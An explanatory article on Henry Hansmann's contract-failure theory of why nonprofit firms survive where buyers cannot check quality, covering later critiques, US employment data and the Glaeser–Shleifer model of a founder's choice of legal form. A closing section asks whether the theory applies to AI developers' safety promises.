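# Contract failure: why nonprofit firms survive where buyers cannot check quality, and whether the logic reaches AI developers

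## What a nonprofit firm is and why its survival needs explaining

Contract failure is an economic theory of why nonprofit firms exist and why, in some industries, they compete successfully with for-profit firms. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed it in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. The name refers to situations in which buyers or donors cannot judge, specify or enforce what they are paying for, so an ordinary contract does not protect them. Hansmann argued that they then have reason to prefer a firm that cannot pay out its profits, because it gains less by cheating them. Researchers have tested and disputed the idea ever since.

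### What the law forbids

A nonprofit firm may earn profits but may not pay them out to the people who control it, including its members, officers, directors and trustees. This legal ban is called the nondistribution constraint.

A nonprofit does not have to break even, although the name leads many people to think it does. The law professors Hwang and Lund point out in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) that nonprofits often take in more than they spend. For example, a nonprofit hospital with $500 million in income and $480 million in costs has legally made a profit of $20 million. It may use the money to build a new wing or lower its prices, or keep it in the bank, but it may not divide it among its trustees. It may still pay its surgeons and its chief executive, sometimes very well, and pay interest on a loan, provided that each payment is a reasonable price for the work or the capital.

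Being a nonprofit is also different from being tax-exempt. In the United States, organisations incorporate as nonprofits under state law, and the federal tax authority decides whether they owe tax. About 1.3 million American organisations are called nonprofits, including churches, universities and social clubs. Most of the employment figures below cover only the charitable and religious organisations that qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code.

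Hansmann called the people who supply a nonprofit's income its "patrons", and sorted nonprofits by who their patrons are. Donative nonprofits, such as Hansmann's example of the Salvation Army, get most of their income from gifts. Commercial nonprofits, including most nonprofit hospitals, get most of theirs from charging for services. The division is a matter of degree, since the Salvation Army also runs thrift shops and hospitals also seek gifts from wealthy donors. Commercial nonprofits are harder to explain because they sell the same kinds of service as for-profit firms, often in the same town.

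Two other legal arrangements resemble the nonprofit firm. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that may distribute profits, but its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. An enterprise foundation is a nonprofit foundation or trust that controls an operating business, as the Carlsberg Foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg.

### Why nonprofits ought to lose

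Suppose that a hospital manager could save $1 million a year by renegotiating the laundry contract, but doing so would require some unpleasant meetings. In a for-profit hospital, the saving ultimately belongs to the shareholders. They therefore have a motive to notice if the manager doesn't bother, and they can respond by electing different directors, putting proposals to a vote, or suing on the company's behalf. In a nonprofit hospital, nobody may take the saving for themselves. The trustees gain nothing personally from thrift, and the manager may well prefer to avoid the meetings.

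Economists use the term agency costs for what an organisation loses when the people who run it serve themselves instead of those they are supposed to serve. Every large organisation has these costs, but nonprofits lack the usual remedy because they have no shareholders. State attorneys general officially supervise nonprofits, but Hwang and Lund describe their offices as short of the resources and incentives to watch closely. Donors can watch too, but few give it much attention, and a commercial nonprofit may have few donors.

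Nonprofits are also at a disadvantage in raising money for growth. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it must expand out of gifts, loans and past profits. A for-profit rival that spots unmet demand can raise capital and open a second site while the nonprofit is still saving up. Hansmann accepted all this, and expected nonprofits to be slower to meet demand and more wasteful with staff and materials. Tax exemption offsets some of these disadvantages, and any account of nonprofit survival has to consider it. Still, the theory of the firm predicts that for-profit competitors should undercut nonprofits and replace them over the years.

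In some industries this has not happened. *Control Without Ownership* (2025), a study of hospitals by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios that Hwang and Lund cite, reports that about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close in an average year, and that the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. This is evidence against the idea that competition steadily weeds out nonprofits, but it doesn't prove that they are well managed. A for-profit owner closes a losing hospital to recover the remaining capital, whereas nobody at a nonprofit could keep that capital.

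### Where nonprofits are common and where they are rare

Nonprofits provided 9.9% of American private-sector jobs in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit organizations state and regional employment trends*. The education sector and the health care and social assistance sector together accounted for 83% of those jobs, so few industries have a nonprofit share close to the average.

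The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) gives ownership shares for hospitals, and *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* (2025), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives them for nursing homes. The last three rows of the table are calculated from 2017 job counts in Erik Friesenhahn's article *Nonprofits* (2024), written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

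| Industry and measure | Nonprofit | For-profit | Government | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community hospitals, fiscal 2024 | 58% | 24% | 18% | American Hospital Association |
| Nursing facilities, July 2025 | 20% | 73% | 7% | KFF |
| Child day care, private-sector jobs, 2017 | 29% | 71% | outside the count | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Repair and maintenance of all kinds, private-sector jobs, 2017 | 0.09% | 99.91% | outside the count | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
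| Manufacturing of all kinds, private-sector jobs, 2017 | 0.06% | 99.94% | outside the count | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Hwang and Lund give a lower for-profit share, writing that only 1,214 of the country's 6,093 hospitals, or 20%, are for-profit. Their source is the previous year's edition, the American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on US Hospitals 2025* (2025), in which 1,214 is the number of for-profit *community* hospitals, out of 5,112. Community hospitals are the non-federal, mostly short-stay hospitals open to the public; the total of 6,093 also includes federal hospitals, psychiatric hospitals and some others. The for-profit share of community hospitals is therefore 24%, the same as in the newest data. Their point still holds, since nonprofits outnumber for-profits by more than two to one.

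Nonprofits' share of the hospital sector is even larger when measured by jobs. They had 84% of private-sector hospital employment in 2017, partly because the average nonprofit hospital establishment employed 814 people, compared with 167 at the average for-profit one.

Nearly three-quarters of American nursing homes are for-profit, and nonprofits accounted for only 22% of skilled nursing jobs in 2017. These figures should raise doubts about the theory of contract failure. Hansmann treated nursing care as a model case, since many residents are too frail to judge their care or to complain about it. If contract failure gives nonprofits an edge in this industry, that edge has not been enough to win them most of the market.

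The nonprofit share of childcare depends on what one counts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Equity Investments in Large For-Profit Child Care Organizations* (2024), for-profits made up only about a third of childcare centres in a 2019 survey. The Administration for Children and Families' *How Are Center-Based Early Childhood Education Programs Funded?* (2017), using 2012 data, places about half of the children in centre-based care in nonprofit centres. Both sources include government-run centres. The 29% in the table measures something different because it comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only private-sector jobs and labels as for-profit every establishment it cannot match to a 501(c)(3) organisation. Nonprofits are a large presence in childcare by either measure, though perhaps not a majority.

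The car industry is at the opposite extreme. Car repair has so few nonprofit jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no figure for them, and the 0.09% in the table covers all repair and maintenance. The Bureau also gives no separate figure for car making, but in manufacturing as a whole, nonprofits had 7,464 of the 12.4 million jobs.

This pattern is old, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit Sector Research Data* show little change between 2007 and 2022 in how nonprofit jobs are spread across industries. Between 2007 and 2017, nonprofit employment grew by 19% and for-profit employment by 6%, mostly because nonprofits were concentrated in industries that were growing quickly. Within health care and social assistance, for-profit jobs grew by 37% over the decade and nonprofit jobs by 16%; within education the figures were 29% and 21%. So nonprofits have survived and grown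 in their main industries, while losing some of their share of jobs to for-profits.

### Quality that buyers cannot see, and quality they cannot prove

Hansmann's explanation for the pattern begins with information. Markets serve buyers well when buyers can compare what is on offer, agree clearly on a product and a price, and tell afterwards whether the seller kept the bargain. Someone buying garden chairs can do all of this, but a driver with squealing brakes often cannot. The mechanic says the brake discs are worn out and replaces them for $400. The mechanic knows whether the old discs were worn, but the driver will probably never find out, because the brakes work either way. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not.

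The driver's problem is that the buyer cannot observe quality. A different problem, easily confused with this one, arises when the buyer can observe quality but cannot prove it in court. Consider a woman who visits her father in a nursing home every afternoon. She sees that the aides take twenty minutes to answer his bell and rush him through his meals, so she knows, as the home does, that the care is poor. The contract promises "attentive care", and to win a lawsuit she would have to persuade a judge of what those words require, then show that the home fell short on days for which the home kept the only written record. Economists call such quality observable but not verifiable. The term "hidden quality" covers both her case and the driver's.

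The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better information helps the driver. A second mechanic could inspect the old discs, or a consumer group could send test cars to local garages. It does much less for the daughter, who already has the information. She can move her father elsewhere or warn other families, but how well that protects her depends on how hard it is to move a frail man and on whether anyone listens. The driver doesn't know whether there is anything to warn people about, so cannot do even this. A more detailed contract would help neither of them, because the driver would not notice a breach and the daughter could not prove one.

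Hidden quality cannot fully explain where nonprofits thrive, however. Car repair is a standard example of hidden quality, yet nonprofit garages hardly exist. Dentistry is another, since few patients can tell whether a filling was necessary, and nonprofits had only about 1% of the jobs in American dental offices in 2017. Some other factor must explain why nonprofits are common among hospitals but not dental offices. Hansmann suggested a possible one when he considered medicines, which buyers also know less about than sellers. According to Hwang and Lund, he thought nonprofit drug companies did not exist because each purchase is small and buyers can easily switch. The same reasoning would apply to brake discs, and perhaps to fillings. But it does not fully hold even for medicines, since the generic drug maker Civica is now a nonprofit.

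Hwang and Lund also raise the opposite objection, that nonprofits do well even where quality is not hidden. They cite IKEA's furniture, Hershey's chocolate, and Mahle, a German car-parts supplier owned almost entirely by a foundation. How much these cases count against Hansmann depends on how one defines a nonprofit. All three are businesses controlled by foundations or trusts, which Hwang and Lund deliberately include in what they call nonprofit enterprise. Hansmann's original article was about firms that are themselves nonprofit, and those are nearly absent from American manufacturing, as his theory would predict. The success of foundation-controlled manufacturers still needs explaining, but that is a question about who should control a company and may have little to do with reassuring customers.

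### The question for AI developers

Two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also chosen unusual legal forms. Hwang and Lund (2025) group both with enterprise foundations, OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it and Anthropic because a trust oversees its benefit corporation. Both companies make claims about safety. A developer may say that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, or that it would hold back a model it judged too risky.

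Customers can see how well a model writes or programs but not most of what happened during its training and testing, so they are in the position of the driver at the garage. If a developer promises "adequate" safeguards, an outsider who doubted them might know a good deal and still be unable to prove a breach, like the daughter in the nursing home example. These seem to be the conditions under which Hansmann expected buyers to value a limit on profit. It is not yet clear whether the limits these companies have accepted are of the right kind, or whether anyone chooses an AI developer because of them.

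## How a ban on paying out profit can reassure buyers and donors

Hansmann's 1980 argument starts from a payer who cannot tell whether a producer kept its promise. Suppose a nursing home charges each resident $9,000 a month, a price based on having three aides on every night shift. The residents are asleep or confused and their relatives are at home, so hardly anyone would notice if there were only two. Dropping one aide saves $100,000 a year. The owner of a for-profit home can keep that money. The manager of a nonprofit home could make the same cut but could not take the saving as profit, and would still face unhappy staff and the risk of a scandal, so has less reason to do it. A family that understands this will prefer the nonprofit home if the two charge the same, and may choose it even if it charges somewhat more.

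How much more the family pays depends on how wasteful the nonprofit is. If weak incentives to economise make it 5% more expensive, the family pays an extra $450 a month, and will do so only if they value protection against hidden cuts at least that much. Economists later put this trade-off into a formal model.

The same manager would face different temptations in a for-profit and a nonprofit nursing home, so the argument doesn't require nonprofit managers to be kinder people. The argument addresses only one cause of bad care, since a lazy or incompetent manager can run a dreadful home without making any profit.

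*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) described a nonprofit's charter as a second, broader contract. A family cannot enforce a nursing home's promise of attentive care, so it relies on the home's promise to spend all its income on the services it exists to provide. It is easier to prove that a home paid its trustees a dividend than that an aide was slow to answer a bell. The promise protects families less if managers can take money out in other ways, such as inflated salaries, and Hansmann conceded that the authorities often policed the ban poorly.

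Parts of this reasoning are older. In *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow noted that for-profit hospitals had only about 3% of American hospital beds in 1958, while private nonprofits had 30% and government hospitals had the rest. He suggested that subsidies might make nonprofit hospitals cheaper for patients, or that patients and the doctors who referred them might be suspicious of anyone who made a profit from illness. Patients cannot test medical care before consuming it, so they have to trust the doctor, and Arrow called the word "profit" "a signal that denies the trust relations". Ten years later, the economists Richard Nelson and Michael Krashinsky similarly suggested that parents who found the quality of day care hard to judge might look for a provider they could trust not to exploit them.

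Arrow treated profit-seeking as a bad sign about a seller's intentions. Hansmann gave this suspicion a firmer basis by arguing that the legal ban on paying out profit changes what the seller stands to gain, so a buyer has some reason for trust even without knowing the seller's intentions. He also extended the idea from patients and parents to donors.

### What the payer cannot check

Hansmann treated donors as a kind of buyer. People who give to the Red Cross are in effect buying disaster relief, and do not mean to let its directors spend the money however they like. He could therefore apply the same argument to charities, radio stations and nursing homes, although what the payer cannot check differs among them.

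Donors to famine relief cannot check whether the aid was delivered. Hansmann imagined a for-profit rival to the charity CARE that promised to give 100 pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for $10. The children would know whether the milk came, but the donor has no contact with them, so the owners could send less milk, or none, and keep the money. Buying something for another person does not always create this difficulty. The law professor Ira Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, gives the example of ordering a rose for his wife, where he can easily learn whether it arrived.

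Donors to listener-supported radio face a different difficulty. Radio is a public good, meaning that it costs little more to provide to many people than to one, and that it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. A listener who gives a station $50 can hear the programmes and judge them for herself, but she cannot find out whether her $50 made any difference to them. If the station has a budget of $2 million, an owner could pocket her gift and she would hear the same broadcasts. The economist Estelle James, whose analysis Ellman summarises, explained that a profit-seeking owner would do this because the gift does not depend on how much the station produces, so there is no reason to spend it on producing more. An owner who is barred from keeping the money has to spend it on something, and better programmes are an obvious choice.

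The ban removes only one reason for refusing to give. People can still enjoy the station without giving anything, which is the free-rider problem. Hansmann thought the same reasoning explained why nonprofits conduct heart research and lobby for tax reform.

Hansmann's last group of cases is complex personal services such as nursing care, day care, hospital care and education. Customers know they are getting a service but can't be sure how good it is. A nursing home resident may be too ill to judge. A parent sees the day care centre only at drop-off and pick-up, and a two-year-old can't reliably describe the day. A hospital patient often doesn't know which treatment was needed, let alone whether the surgeon performed it well, and the outcome may reveal little because, as Arrow pointed out, recovery is unpredictable. All these customers have to leave a great deal to the provider's discretion.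 Hansmann claims that providers are less likely to abuse that discretion if they cannot keep the money they save.

### Do donors and customers have the same problem?

Ellman thought Hansmann was wrong to group donors and customers together as "patrons". Donors have trouble finding out the marginal impact of a gift, meaning how much more the organisation does because of it. Customers don't have this problem, because someone who buys a carrot has the carrot, and a parent who pays a nursery can see that it has admitted the child. Customers may find quality hard to judge, but Ellman denied that a ban on paying out profit would help them with that.

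Ellman accepted much of the theory as applied to donors, with reservations. Someone who wants to help poor undergraduates can earmark a gift to a university for financial aid, but the university may then move some of its own aid money to research without the donor ever knowing. The ban on paying out profit rules out the use donors like least, enriching the managers, but not the others. Very large donors can do better by paying for a whole building that the university would not otherwise have built, and foundations can write their own conditions into their grants. A person giving $50 can do neither, and will not hire a lawyer to check whether the charity obeyed the rules. Ellman therefore saw a use for a standard legal form, enforced by the state. He compared it to the "prime" grade on beef, which saves shoppers from inspecting the meat as long as every seller who uses the label meets the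 standard.

His case against applying the theory to customers rests largely on day care. He doubted that parents were ignorant about its quality. In a San Francisco survey by Jamie Newton, a substantial majority of people who bought childcare said a programme's quality was very easy or moderately easy to judge. They also rated nonprofit or for-profit status the least important attribute on Newton's list.

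These answers measure parents' confidence rather than their accuracy, so they don't prove that parents can judge quality. They are still a problem for Hansmann's theory, which requires that buyers can't judge quality and know they can't. A parent who wrongly believes she can judge a nursery has no reason to seek out a nonprofit one.

Ellman also complained that rules about money do not control the quality of care. A manager who takes no money improperly may still choose teaching methods that a parent dislikes, or buy expensive toys the parent considers useless. Nonprofit nurseries pay the same rent and wages as for-profit ones, so he saw no reason why they should spend more on each child unless they also received donations.

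This overlooks the incentive central to Hansmann's argument. He claimed only that the ban weakens the motive to save money by providing bad care, not that it makes bad care illegal. Even if wages are the same everywhere, nurseries can differ in how many people they employ, and a for-profit owner who employs one fewer keeps the wage saved. If parents cannot see the cut, price competition will not prevent it and may encourage it, because a nursery with fewer staff can charge less. The ban can therefore help customers with some failures of quality, though it cannot settle a disagreement about Montessori methods.

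A stronger objection in Ellman's article is that the ban stops money from going to owners but does not stop managers from moving it to projects they prefer. According to James's research, many universities regularly made a profit on undergraduate teaching and spent it on research and graduate education, and the Metropolitan Opera used the profit from its ballet productions to subsidise opera. A university manager who wants more research has a motive to skimp on undergraduate teaching, even though the manager cannot keep any of the savings. A donor who cares about the university as a whole may not mind, but an undergraduate paying tuition is not much better protected than a for-profit firm's customer.

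Hansmann proposed that a hospital which overcharged some patients to subsidise others should have to prove that the policy served the interests of its patrons as a class. Ellman expected such a rule to produce endless lawsuits about what each service cost. He also pointed out that if nonprofits owed special duties to everyone who bought from them, those duties would have covered customers of the profitable noodle factory that New York University's law school once owned.

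Ellman argued that nurseries without donors are nonprofit because parents want control. Parents cannot list in advance every decision that will matter to them over several years of childcare, so some of them set up a nursery and choose its managers. The ban on dividends then means that any surplus goes into better care or lower fees. This convincingly explains parent-run nurseries and social clubs, but it doesn't explain most hospitals and nursing homes, which Hansmann classed among the nonprofits that their patrons do not control. Ellman suggested that hospitals might choose the form largely for its tax advantages.

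Hansmann later moved some way towards Ellman's position. In *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hansmann, 1996), he wrote that the theory was most obviously convincing when people pay for services to third parties or for public goods. He called its application to commercial nonprofits "controversial" because both logic and the available evidence gave reason to doubt that they offered much better quality than for-profit firms at similar prices. Researchers have since learned much more about nursing homes and childcare.

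He did name consumer savings banks in the early nineteenth century as one clear case in which the nonprofit form arose to protect customers, though he thought it might be the only one. A depositor could not easily watch what a bank did with her savings, and a profit-seeking owner could gamble with them, keep the winnings and leave her with the losses. Depositors are customers, not donors, so the case counters any claim that the theory applies only to donors. But a single case from two centuries ago is weak evidence for applying the theory to modern hospitals.

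### Why there are no nonprofit garages

Car repair is a problem for the theory even if customers can suffer from contract failure. Shaviro (1997), in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, calls it his favourite test. Drivers distrust garages and often agree to costly work because they fear a breakdown, yet they have not turned to nonprofit garages.

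Hansmann had discussed the example in 1980, when he called the nonprofit form "a rather crude consumer protection device" and suggested that contract failure would seldom be bad enough to justify it when people buy things for their own use. Shaviro was not persuaded, because a driver seems no more likely to discover that an engine repair was unnecessary than a patient is to discover that a treatment was. Donors to famine relief may even be better placed than the driver, because they deal with a few large organisations such as the Red Cross, which have reputations to protect.

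Hansmann's reply also risks being circular. If the only evidence that contract failure is mild in car repair is the absence of nonprofit garages, the theory can fit any pattern. Testing it would require a separate measure of how severe contract failure is, such as how often buyers pay for unnecessary work and how much it costs them.

Hansmann also answered that the ban's effect depends on the efficient size of a firm. It changes little in a small business. If a mechanic turned his two-bay garage into a nonprofit, he could raise his own salary in good years, and it would be hard to show that the salary was unreasonable. In a large hospital, much of the profit would otherwise go to investors who do no work there, and the ban prevents that. Shaviro agreed that the ban has more effect in large organisations, but replied that they need it less because they have more reputation to lose.

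Shaviro's own explanation is about the people who work in nonprofits. He argued that taking away the profit motive leaves open what will replace it. Charities, universities and public radio stations attract people who care about the work, some of whom will accept lower pay to do it. Donors and customers know this and find it reassuring. They would not have the same confidence in a nonprofit garage, and would probably suspect a scam or expect the poor service they associate with New York's Department of Motor Vehicles. The ban may reassure the workers too, since people who accept a low salary for the sake of a cause do not want an owner to keep the money saved.

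Shaviro regarded this as a change of emphasis, since Hansmann had acknowledged that cultural norms and individual preferences might make the nonprofit form work better in some fields than in others. Shaviro also admitted that explanations based on people's tastes can be a type of cheating, because they make it too easy to avoid testing a theory.

Dentistry is a rough test of Shaviro's explanation and does not support it especially well. Dentists belong to a caring profession, yet nonprofit dental offices are rare. Firm size explains this better, because dental practices, like garages, are mostly small. But day care centres are small too, and nonprofits are common among them. Neither factor explains the whole pattern, and gifts, subsidies and parents' wish for control probably matter as well. A buyer's ignorance is not enough to bring a nonprofit into existence. The ban must also make a real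 difference to what the people in charge can take home, and buyers need some reason to expect those people to do good work without the profit.

### When the form is worth its cost

In 1981 Hansmann wrote that the advantages of the nonprofit form were likely to clearly outweigh its disadvantages only when contract failure was relatively severe. He thought the economy roughly fitted this pattern. There are almost no for-profit charities, because donors so obviously need protection, and almost no nonprofits selling farm produce or standard industrial equipment, where buyers need very little. Hospitals, nursing homes and day care centres fall in between, which he thought was why nonprofit and for-profit providers competed for the same customers. He added that tax law, regulation and subsidies had distorted the pattern.

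By 1996 Hansmann was less worried about everyday waste in nonprofits. The managers of large for-profit companies are also employees who keep little of the profit, and nonprofit managers have their own reasons to control costs, since they want their organisations to survive and grow. Studies of health care and similar services had not clearly shown that nonprofits were worse at controlling costs. He considered slow adjustment to changes in demand a more serious fault. For-profit firms can usually meet new demand that nonprofits are slow to serve, but nonprofits are also slow to shrink when demand falls, and for-profit firms cannot correct this once they have all left the market.

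He illustrated the danger with two imaginary hospitals in the same town, one for-profit and one nonprofit. Each has $100 million in net assets, treats only paying patients and pays tax at 50%. The for-profit hospital earns $15 million a year, or $7.5 million after tax. Its investors could get the same 7.5% return elsewhere, so it neither grows nor shrinks. The nonprofit is less efficient and earns $6 million, or $3 million after tax. Investors earning only 3% would want to sell the hospital to someone who could run it better, but the nonprofit has no investors. Its managers can spend the $3 million on new buildings and equipment and expand by 3% a year. The nonprofit may eventually drive the more efficient hospital out of business.

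No patient in this example prefers the nonprofit because of its legal form, and it receives neither gifts nor subsidies. It survives because it already has its capital and does not have to pay anyone for it. If patients valued the ban on paying out profit, that would explain why nonprofits make up a large share of American hospitals and close less often, but the same pattern could arise even if patients never considered the ban.

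## A model of the founder's choice between the two forms

Hansmann explained why buyers might prefer a nonprofit, but a founder who chooses that form gives up the right to the profit. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked when a completely selfish founder would do this. They answered that the ban on taking profit makes the founder's promise of good quality believable. Buyers pay more for a service they expect to be good, and the higher price can be worth more to the founder than taking the profit in cash.

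The model grew out of work on privatisation. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny had argued in *The Proper Scope of Government* that a private contractor running a public service usually cuts costs too hard, because he ignores the damage to any quality that the contract does not cover. In the 2001 article, the founder chooses a level of quality. The version below follows the same reasoning but has the founder spend effort on cutting costs, as in the privatisation model, because this makes the temptation to sacrifice quality easier to see.

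### How much each founder shades

The founder chooses a legal form, sells one unit of a service and collects the price, and only then decides how much effort, E, to spend on cutting costs. Her effort reduces costs by K(E), which rises with effort but flattens out because the easy savings come first. It also lowers hidden quality, which economists call quality shading. Buyers value this loss at mE, where m is the loss per unit of effort.

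Glaeser and Shleifer assume that quality is observable but not verifiable, as it was for the daughter in the nursing home, whereas Hansmann had put more weight on buyers who cannot observe it. Glaeser and Shleifer thought that in many cases, such as schools that hire worse teachers or nursing homes that sedate residents, the problem was an incomplete contract rather than buyers' ignorance. The difference does not affect the founder's calculation in a single sale, because buyers pay before they can observe quality, but it matters a good deal when they can buy again.

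The for-profit founder keeps every dollar she saves, so she cuts until one more unit of effort saves exactly what it costs her, at the point where K′(E) = 1.

The nonprofit founder must take her profit as perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays. Each dollar spent this way is worth only d to her, where d is less than 1, because with cash she could have bought the same things or anything else. She therefore stops where dK′(E) = 1. If d is 0.8, she pursues a saving only if a dollar's worth of effort brings in at least $1.25. Since K flattens out, she reaches that point sooner than a for-profit founder would, and so she shades less. The model's first proposition is that hidden quality is higher in the nonprofit, although its founder still shades.

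Buyers foresee this and reduce what they will pay by mE. The for-profit founder would therefore like to promise to cut less, but buyers would not believe her, because she would profit from breaking the promise once she had their money. Choosing the nonprofit form credibly weakens her motive to raise profit, which Glaeser and Shleifer call having soft incentives. Buyers gain nothing in this model, because under either form they pay exactly what they expect the service to be worth. The founder gets the whole benefit of being trusted.

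### When the founder chooses the nonprofit form

Let S be what buyers would pay for the service without any shading, minus the basic cost of producing it. Let F be the effort that the for-profit founder chooses and N the lower effort that the nonprofit founder chooses. The founder picks the nonprofit form if

d[S − mN + K(N)] − N > S − mF + K(F) − F.

Rearranging the terms separates the gain from the cost:

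m(F − N) − {[K(F) − F] − [K(N) − N]} > (1 − d)[S − mN + K(N)].

The left side is the extra amount that buyers pay for less shading, minus the net savings that the nonprofit founder forgoes. The right side is the part of the nonprofit's profit that goes to waste because she must take it as perquisites.

The left side grows with m and the right side shrinks, so there is a single cutoff, m\*. Founders choose the nonprofit form when m is above m\* and the for-profit form when it is below. This is Glaeser and Shleifer's second proposition. The published statement reverses the two sides, but their discussion and proof have them right, as does a later restatement in Vlassopoulos's *Quality, reputation and the choice of organizational form* (2009).

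Suppose a founder sells one resident a year of nursing care. The numbers in this example are invented, not Glaeser and Shleifer's, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars. Let K(E) = k + 2√E, where k is a saving that takes no effort, and let d = 0.8. Let A = S + k be the surplus before any shading.

Since K′(E) = 1/√E, the for-profit founder chooses E = 1. The nonprofit founder sets 0.8/√E = 1 and chooses E = 0.64. Their payoffs are:

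- for-profit: A − m + 2 − 1 = A + 1 − m
- nonprofit: 0.8(A − 0.64m + 1.6) − 0.64 = 0.8A − 0.512m + 0.64

The founder chooses the nonprofit form when m exceeds about 0.41A + 0.74. The table compares a modest surplus with a large one when m is 3.

| Thousands of dollars, m = 3 | For-profit, A = 5 | Nonprofit, A = 5 | For-profit, A = 50 | Nonprofit, A = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 4.00 | 4.68 | 49.00 | 49.68 |
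| What the profit is worth to the founder | 4.00 | 3.74 | 49.00 | 39.74 |
| Cost of her effort | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Founder's payoff | 3.00 | 3.10 | 48.00 | 39.10 |

With a surplus of 5, the founder chooses the nonprofit form. The nonprofit makes more profit than the for-profit because its higher price more than covers its higher costs. The founder loses a fifth of that profit's value by taking it as perquisites, but she is still slightly better off because she puts less effort into cutting costs.

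The nonprofit form is a poor substitute for a contract that a court could enforce. If the founder could bind herself to any level of effort, she would choose only 0.0625 and earn 5.25, rather than the 3.10 she earns as a nonprofit. But where shading does more harm, the service may be offered only if the founder can choose the nonprofit form. With A still at 5, a for-profit home stops being worth running once m passes 6, while a nonprofit home remains worth running until m is about 9.

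If a stricter ban lowers d to 0.5, the nonprofit founder shades only 0.25 instead of 0.64, but her payoff drops to about 2.4 and she chooses the for-profit form. Glaeser and Shleifer prove more generally that no selfish founder will accept the ban when perquisites are worth little enough. So a regulator who eliminated every perk would improve existing nonprofits but discourage new ones.

### Why high profits favour the for-profit form

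At a surplus of 50 the founder does much worse with the nonprofit form, although buyers care about quality as much as before. The gain from being trusted is 1.04 in both cases, because it depends on how much less the nonprofit founder shades, not on how profitable the business is. The cost of the ban is a fifth of the profit, so it rises from 0.94 to 9.94. At that level of profit the founder would choose the nonprofit form only if m were above about 21.

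Glaeser and Shleifer's third result generalises this. The more profitable the business, whether because buyers will pay more or because costs are lower, the less attractive the nonprofit form is to its founder. If founders in one industry differ in their costs, those with low costs choose the for-profit form and those with high costs choose the nonprofit form. This complicates comparisons of efficiency, because nonprofits in such an industry would have higher average costs even if the legal form had no effect on how well firms were run.

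The prediction applies most strongly to founders who expect enormous profits, and OpenAI's move away from a purely nonprofit form is consistent with it. But the prediction is about self-interested founders, and a business that needs a lot of capital has other reasons to avoid a form that cannot sell shares.

The hospital conversions that Glaeser and Shleifer discuss fit the profitability prediction badly and cannot count as support for it. When managed care plans cut hospital revenues, a significant number of nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, although the simple model predicts that lower profits make the nonprofit form more attractive. Glaeser and Shleifer explain the conversions by treating doctors as the people the hospital has to reassure. Doctors like nonprofit hospitals because the profit goes into salaries, research and equipment, so they benefit less from the form when there is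 little profit to spend. That may be right, but it means that falling profits can push hospitals toward either form, depending on whose trust matters.

The model also allows both forms to exist in the same industry. If most buyers care about hidden quality and a few do not, for-profit firms can serve those few. Besley and Malcomson (2018), in *Competition in public service provision*, apply a similar idea to state-funded schools and hospitals, where users do not pay and providers compete on quality. In their model, a for-profit entrant supplies no hidden quality, so it must offer markedly better visible quality to win users from a nonprofit. They find that users are better off when such a firm enters, as long as the nonprofit stays open.

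### Founders who care about quality

Most founders of nonprofits seem to care about more than money. Glaeser and Shleifer mention Jean-Henri Dunant, who founded the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino and spent most of his life in poverty. In the published model, each founder suffers a penalty, b, for every unit by which quality falls short. This penalty can represent conscience or loss of reputation. Under a condition on the shape of the cost curve, founders with a higher b choose the nonprofit form.

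The condition excludes the case where buyers already trust a founder who is known to care, and so she can charge a high price without giving up anything. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have run a for-profit firm and still convinced everyone that she would look after the poor.

Even slight concern for quality can produce this result. Suppose that the founder in the nursing home example minds each $1 of harm to quality as much as losing 10 cents, and that buyers know it. As a for-profit she would shade about 0.59, which is less than the selfish founder shades even as a nonprofit. With m at 3 and A at 5, her payoff is about 4.0 as a for-profit and 3.6 as a nonprofit, so she chooses the for-profit form, whereas the selfish founder chose the nonprofit. With the quadratic cost curve that Vlassopoulos uses, however, founders who care more do lean towards the nonprofit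 form. The claim that caring founders choose nonprofits is therefore much less secure than the claim that nonprofits shade less.

When buyers cannot tell which founders care about quality, the choice of form can work as a signal, because giving up profit is a smaller sacrifice for a founder who values quality than for one who wants only money. Glaeser and Shleifer describe this possibility but do not model it, and how reliable the signal is depends on how hard it is to fake.

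### Donors and employees

To add donors to the model, Glaeser and Shleifer drop the assumption that every dollar of perquisites is worth the same to the founder. The first new office chair is worth more than the fifth, so d falls as the organisation gets richer. Suppose a donor who hopes to improve quality gives money without conditions. In a for-profit firm, the gift does not change quality, because the founder pockets it and a dollar saved by shading is still worth a dollar to her. In a nonprofit, the gift makes further money less valuable to the founder, so she has less reason to shade. In the nursing home example, a gift that lowered d from 0.8 to 0.6 would reduce her shading from 0.64 to 0.36.

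The model implies a strange theory of donation, in which gifts work by making managers less interested in money. It makes the testable prediction that each dollar of other income should displace a dollar of gifts, because a nonprofit that is already rich has soft incentives anyway. Glaeser and Shleifer cite City Year, a youth service programme that struggled to find private donors when it already had public funding, and Yale and Harvard, which turned to private donors only after their state governments stopped funding them. These cases fit the theory, but they would also fit if donors simply wanted their money to go where it is needed.

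Bilodeau and Slivinski use a different model to reach a similar conclusion about founders. In it, several people want a public good, and whoever sets up the organisation gains by accepting the ban on distributing profits, because the others then contribute more.

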